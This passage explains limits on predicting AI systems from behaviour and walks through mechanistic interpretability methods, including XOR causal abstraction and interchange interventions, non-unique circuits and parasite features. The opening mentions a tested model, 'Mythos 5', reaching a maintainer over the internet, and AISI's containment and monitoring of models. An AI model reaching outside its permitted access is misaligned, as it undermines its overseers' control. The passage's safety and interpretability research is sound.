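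Assumptions about training can rule out actions that tests alone can't. Training may leave a system with a proxy for the intended goal, as it did with the CoinRun agents. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers a medical system whose proxy counts at least 90% of real successes as successes. The minimum gaps in the original example then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. The 90% assumption alone can never exclude a treatment, because the proxy might also count every failure as a success.

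Suppose also that the proxy counts at most 10% of failures as successes. In the earlier example, where 80% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, the system would expect a score of at least 0.65 from treatment 1 and at most 0.42 from treatment 0. We could still exclude treatment 0 without knowing the exact goal. But the argument would fail if the system pursued a different goal outside tests, so we would need evidence from its training that it doesn't.

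Engineers can rule out some actions without predicting the system's choices. If Mythos 5 had had no route to the internet, it could not have reached the maintainer, whatever its beliefs or goals. AISI now puts more work into containing and monitoring the models it tests, because a secure environment has to prevent harm even when a model tries to cause it.

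## Does looking inside a neural network single out one explanation?

An engineer who has a network's weights can read every number it computes on the way to its output, overwrite any of them and let the computation continue. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that uses this access to work out which algorithm a network has learned. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a formal theory for the field, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's inner workings.

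Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations, and usually found that a great many explained the same behaviour. Researchers still often write about finding "the" circuit behind a behaviour, as if there were only one.

### A network with two hidden units

We can work through the method by hand on a made-up network that computes XOR, so it should answer "yes" when exactly one of its inputs a and b is 1. It has two hidden units, where ReLU again turns negative numbers into zero:

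h₁ = a + b

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)

The output is 3h₁ − 4h₂, and anything above 0.25 counts as "yes".

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (yes) |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 (no) |

One possible explanation is that the network computes OR ("at least one") and AND ("both"), and answers "yes" if OR is true and AND is false. To test this we need a *mapping*, which states which activations stand for which values. Here are two:

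- *Reading A*: h₁ is OR (true above 0.5), and h₂ is AND (true above 1).
- *Reading B*: h₁ is AND (true above 1.5), and h₂ is OR (true above 0.25).

Both explanations are *consistent*, meaning that on every input, the gates have the right values and lead to the network's answer. So we can't tell which unit does which job just by reading the activations.

We can use an *interchange intervention* to test whether a network computes its answers the way a proposed algorithm does. We run the network on a base input and a source input, copy one unit's activation from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. We then make the same swap with the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare its answer with the network's. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base–source pairs on which the two answers agree.

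Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we copy h₁ from the source into the base run. Then h₁ becomes 2 and h₂ stays at 0.5, so the network's output is 4, or "yes". Under reading A, OR was already true and AND is still false, so the algorithm also outputs "yes". Under reading B, the swap makes AND true, so the algorithm outputs "no". This refutes reading B, while reading A has 100% accuracy for both units.

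An algorithm that matches a network in this way under every intervention the mapping covers is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Reading A isn't the only causal abstraction of this network. Another algorithm counts the 1s, stores the count in both units together, and answers "yes" if the count is exactly one. If we swap both units at once, the network always gives the source's answer, as this algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that even a network's table of inputs and outputs is a causal abstraction of it, with just two nodes.

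| Account | Ordinary outputs | Ordinary activations | Swapping both units | Swapping h₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Reading B | fits | fits | fits | contradicted |
| Counting | fits | fits | fits | no prediction |
| Input–output table | fits | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |

Swapping h₁ alone could not have refuted the last two accounts, because neither implies a particular result for that swap. A perfect score therefore means little unless the account also specifies which results would have counted against it.

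### Copies and circuits

A *circuit* is a part of the network that includes a path from input to output. It is perfect if it still gives the full network's answers when we delete everything else. In the two-unit network, a perfect circuit needs both hidden units, because the network computes OR with only h₁ and never outputs "yes" with only h₂.

Now suppose the network has two identical copies of each hidden unit, each with half the original output weight. Five sets of hidden units are then enough to compute XOR: all four units together, and the four pairs made of one copy of h₁ and one copy of h₂. Being enough to compute XOR therefore doesn't single out one of these sets as the circuit.

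The location of each gate is also unclear. If we swap one variable at a time, accuracy is 100% whether we place OR in the first copy of h₁, the second or both. The same goes for AND and the copies of h₂, so nine mappings pass. Swapping both variables at once leaves only the mapping that uses both copies of each unit. For example, if the base is (0, 1) and we take both values from (0, 0), the algorithm answers "no". But if we overwrite only one copy of each unit, the other copies still compute XOR for the base, so the output is 0.5, which counts as "yes".

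### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR. They searched for explanations using the two strategies that interpretability researchers use.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, averaging 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. The other strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. The team tried only two algorithms this way, and the network implemented both perfectly. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, even after removing mappings contained in larger ones.

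They list some of the rival explanations for another XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations between them. One of these circuits had 24 interpretations. In 12 of them, one first-layer unit computes NAND ("not both") and its neighbour computes NOR ("neither"), and in the other 12 the roles are swapped. The first unit's gate depends only on the cut between "false" and "true", which makes it NAND at −0.003 and NOR at 0.321. Its activation must therefore fall as the number of ones in the input rises, whereas h₁ increases with that number.

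Interchange interventions were much more selective in this network. Only four of the 56 formulas for XOR had perfect mappings, and there were 12 such mappings in total. The 12 and the 114,230 are counts of different things, but the gap suggests that much of the ambiguity comes from relying on consistency with ordinary activations. Since the accuracy score is based on swapping one variable at a time, swapping several together might shorten the list further, as it did for the duplicated units.

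As the width of each hidden layer rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These figures leave out networks for which the search found nothing. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network and interpretations that spread one gate over several units.

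The researchers trained networks of width three to compute between one and six logic gates at once, expecting that a network with more tasks would use its units more efficiently. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but not beyond that. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, though they are far more complex than a network that computes six logic gates.

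Training on noisy data lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a lower error made little difference. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. They couldn't list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in the small final part. Combining any one of these with the complete earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

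They acknowledge that toy networks on toy tasks differ drastically from large language models. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why it would.

The totals probably make the problem look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If one layer computes OR and the next just passes the result on, two such explanations can both be right. The explanations that swap NAND and NOR conflict more seriously, because they disagree about what each unit does.

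### Groups of neurons in language models

Researchers can test every part of a small group of neurons, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. The AI company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had hardly any effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a group needs, using three smaller models and questions of the same type.

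Each question has two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and replaced their activations with those from running the first step alone. This made the model score the intermediate answer above the final one on 28 of 32 questions, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

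On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model's confidence was lower, but on only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test.

If changing either of two separate groups of neurons can change a model's answer, neither group is the only place where the answer is stored. This doesn't show that either group explains how the model computes the answer. Overwriting the neurons with values from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption.

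Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a successful intervention can mislead. In a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons again had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions, hardly anything changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so they couldn't have carried information about which city to choose, and the model apparently needed them for something else.

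### Maps complex enough to fit any algorithm

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers use an *alignment map* to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap a coordinate between two runs, then translate the result back into activations, which requires the map to be invertible. They can train the map to maximize interchange accuracy.

Most studies allow only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

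- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that the network's inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers usually test. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in one coordinate, while the spare coordinates keep the rest of the information. After a swap, the inverse map returns activations that produce the algorithm's output for that swap, so in effect the map runs the algorithm and the network only produces the answer.

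The second assumption is essential. In the two-unit XOR network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same activations, so no map can recover the first input from them. We can therefore reject the account that the hidden layer stores the first input to compare later with the second, however complex the map. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers almost certainly satisfy the assumption before training.

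They also tested whether a computer could find such maps. One task was to decide, given two pairs of items, whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. In small networks trained on this task, linear maps were less accurate in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results were no longer easy to find there. Non-linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex maps were over 80% accurate even in untrained networks.

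The other task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. But non-linear maps gave perfect interchange accuracy for untrained models of every size, because the maps themselves had learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they can't do the task.

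Without the linearity assumption, we have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its score. But the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that a computer can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. One map the researchers tested failed on sentences with names it hadn't seen in training.

### How researchers might narrow the choice

One response is to allow only simple maps. Researchers have long suspected that networks store many features as directions in the space of activations, and rotations are enough to find those. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly non-linear representations, but that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. If a network stores something non-linearly, a search limited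 to linear maps may miss it.

Even rotations can find features that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine a language model in *Parasite Features* (2026) that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but doesn't connect to anything later in the model.

This could make a rotation misleading. Suppose the neuron's value is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", a number coordinate is −0.5 for both, and the model writes "are" whenever the number coordinate is above zero. If we choose a direction halfway between the two coordinates and copy the position along it from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence, both coordinates rise by 1. The number coordinate is now 0.5, so the model writes "are", as if it used gender to choose the verb.

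In this example, we could notice that the model writes "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. Such a *parasite feature* is harder to detect when the false algorithm and the model agree on unedited inputs. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, the researchers found parasite features in pretrained models on verb agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

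Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to explain the parts they leave out and to show why these don't matter. In the XOR network with duplicated units, this would rule out circuits that include some copies of a unit and ignore the others. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable. *Constructive* causal abstraction also requires each variable in the algorithm to have its own block of network variables, with any unused network variables in a separate block. This makes the explanation's claims about location explicit, but the complex-map theorem shows that it does little to narrow down the possible explanations if we may transform the activations first.

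**Researchers can combine several criteria.** *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient, and objects that it gives only a yes or a no, although explanations can be partly right. Testing a map on new inputs is an obvious criterion to add, since it exposed the maps that failed on unfamiliar names. Replacing activations with those from similar questions also helps, and exposed Yavuz's uninformative neurons. Preferring the simplest explanation helps less. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity never singled out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

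**One response is to accept any explanation that works.** If we only want to predict or control a network, it may not matter that several explanations work equally well. This is reasonable as long as they agree about the change we plan to make. In the XOR network with duplicated units, an engineer who believed that OR was in one copy of h₁ would correctly predict the result of every swap that changed only OR or only AND, but would be wrong about some swaps that changed both.

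Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that each network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. On their account, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the network's activations layer by layer, not just its outputs.

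This standard is demanding, and it handles the swapped gates well. A unit that takes three different values is neither NAND nor NOR, and describing how its value varies with the number of ones is better than calling it either. But the weights already give us an account that matches every activation exactly, and people can't understand it. To simplify it, we have to choose which differences to ignore, and the activations don't determine that choice.

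### Concept lattices inside networks

Three papers from 2026 apply formal concept analysis, the theory behind signature tables, to neural networks. Their tables contain items such as inputs and neurons instead of hypotheses and observations, so their closures don't show which hypotheses the observations can distinguish.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that re-express another network's activations using a large set of neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. The activity of these neurons can be shown in a table with a row for each input, a column for each neuron, and a tick wherever the neuron is active on that input. As in a signature table, the ticks give a Galois connection, here between sets of inputs and sets of neurons.

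The closure of a set of inputs is the smallest set that contains those inputs and that these neurons can pick out by being active together. If every neuron that responds to all the tiger photos also responds to all the lion photos, no combination of neurons can pick out a set with every tiger photo without also including every lion photo, so the closure of the tiger photos includes the lion photos.

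In tests on artificial data with overlapping concepts, autoencoders with about two active neurons per input often failed to separate the concepts, and 59% or 76% of them, depending on the design, shared a closure with another. With about 64 active neurons, around three quarters of the closures contained no other whole concept. The artificial concepts had no hierarchy, but the closures often produced one anyway because of the concepts' relative positions. Features that appear to form a family may therefore reflect this geometry rather than a shared meaning.

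Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Here they used a looser rule than closure, matching each letter to the most selective neuron that responded to at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The tokens this neuron responded to were close to the intended set in only 5% of cases. The match for "b", for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Many of the neurons seemed to represent something like "this letter appears near the start".

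Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds a table with words as rows and attributes such as "can fly" as columns. Each attribute has a direction in the model's space of activations, and a word gets a tick if it lies far enough along that direction. The closure of a set of words contains every word that has all the ticks the words in the set have in common.

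Any table of ticks produces a lattice of concepts, so the useful test is whether the ticks are right. Xiong treated GPT-4o's labels as the correct attributes and tested three models on animals, plants, food, events and types of thought. Xiong scored the ticks by F1, which combines the share of predicted ticks that are right with the share of true ticks that the method finds. The scores ranged from about 70% to 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions. Scores for recovering which categories contain which others were lower, between 57% and 77%.

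Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, starts from the weights instead. The method applies to small classifiers with one layer of ReLU units, which divide the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear. Schmitt writes the weights for each region as binary digits in a three-dimensional table, then looks for solid blocks of ones. Each block becomes a logical expression, and together the expressions give an approximate but more readable description of the function the network computes.

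None of these methods tests rival causal hypotheses. The closures of Zhang and colleagues and of Xiong show what a set of neurons or directions can distinguish, but not whether the model uses those distinctions. The disconnected gender neuron in the parasite example would have its own column and separate "the man" from "the woman" perfectly, but deleting it would not change the model's output. To separate causal hypotheses, we would need a table like the one for the XOR network, with the hypotheses as rows and the results of interventions as columns.

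### Choosing the variables

Access to the internals can settle questions that no behavioural test could. Swapping h₁ showed that reading B was wrong, although both readings give the same output for every input. Overwriting the taxi model's position signal showed that the model used its map, something its routes had not shown.

But the network doesn't come with a list of variables. We could describe the two-unit network using u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₁ − h₂ instead of h₁ and h₂. The output is then 3.5v − 0.5u, and this description is exactly as accurate. Swapping u is a different experiment from swapping h₁, but the weights determine the results of both, so no further experiment could show that one pair contains the "real" variables. An engineer might sensibly prefer h₁ and h₂ because ReLU acts on each unit separately, but that reason comes from the network's design, not from an intervention.

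An auditor therefore has to justify three choices that the weights don't determine: which combinations of units count as a variable, where to divide its values, and how complex the map from the network to an algorithm may be. Making these choices before the test makes a perfect score more informative, because the auditor can't then adjust the map to fit whatever algorithm they hope to find.

Some conclusions don't depend on these choices. The two-unit network's hidden layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) however we redefine the variables, so nothing the rest of the network computes can depend on which input was the 1.
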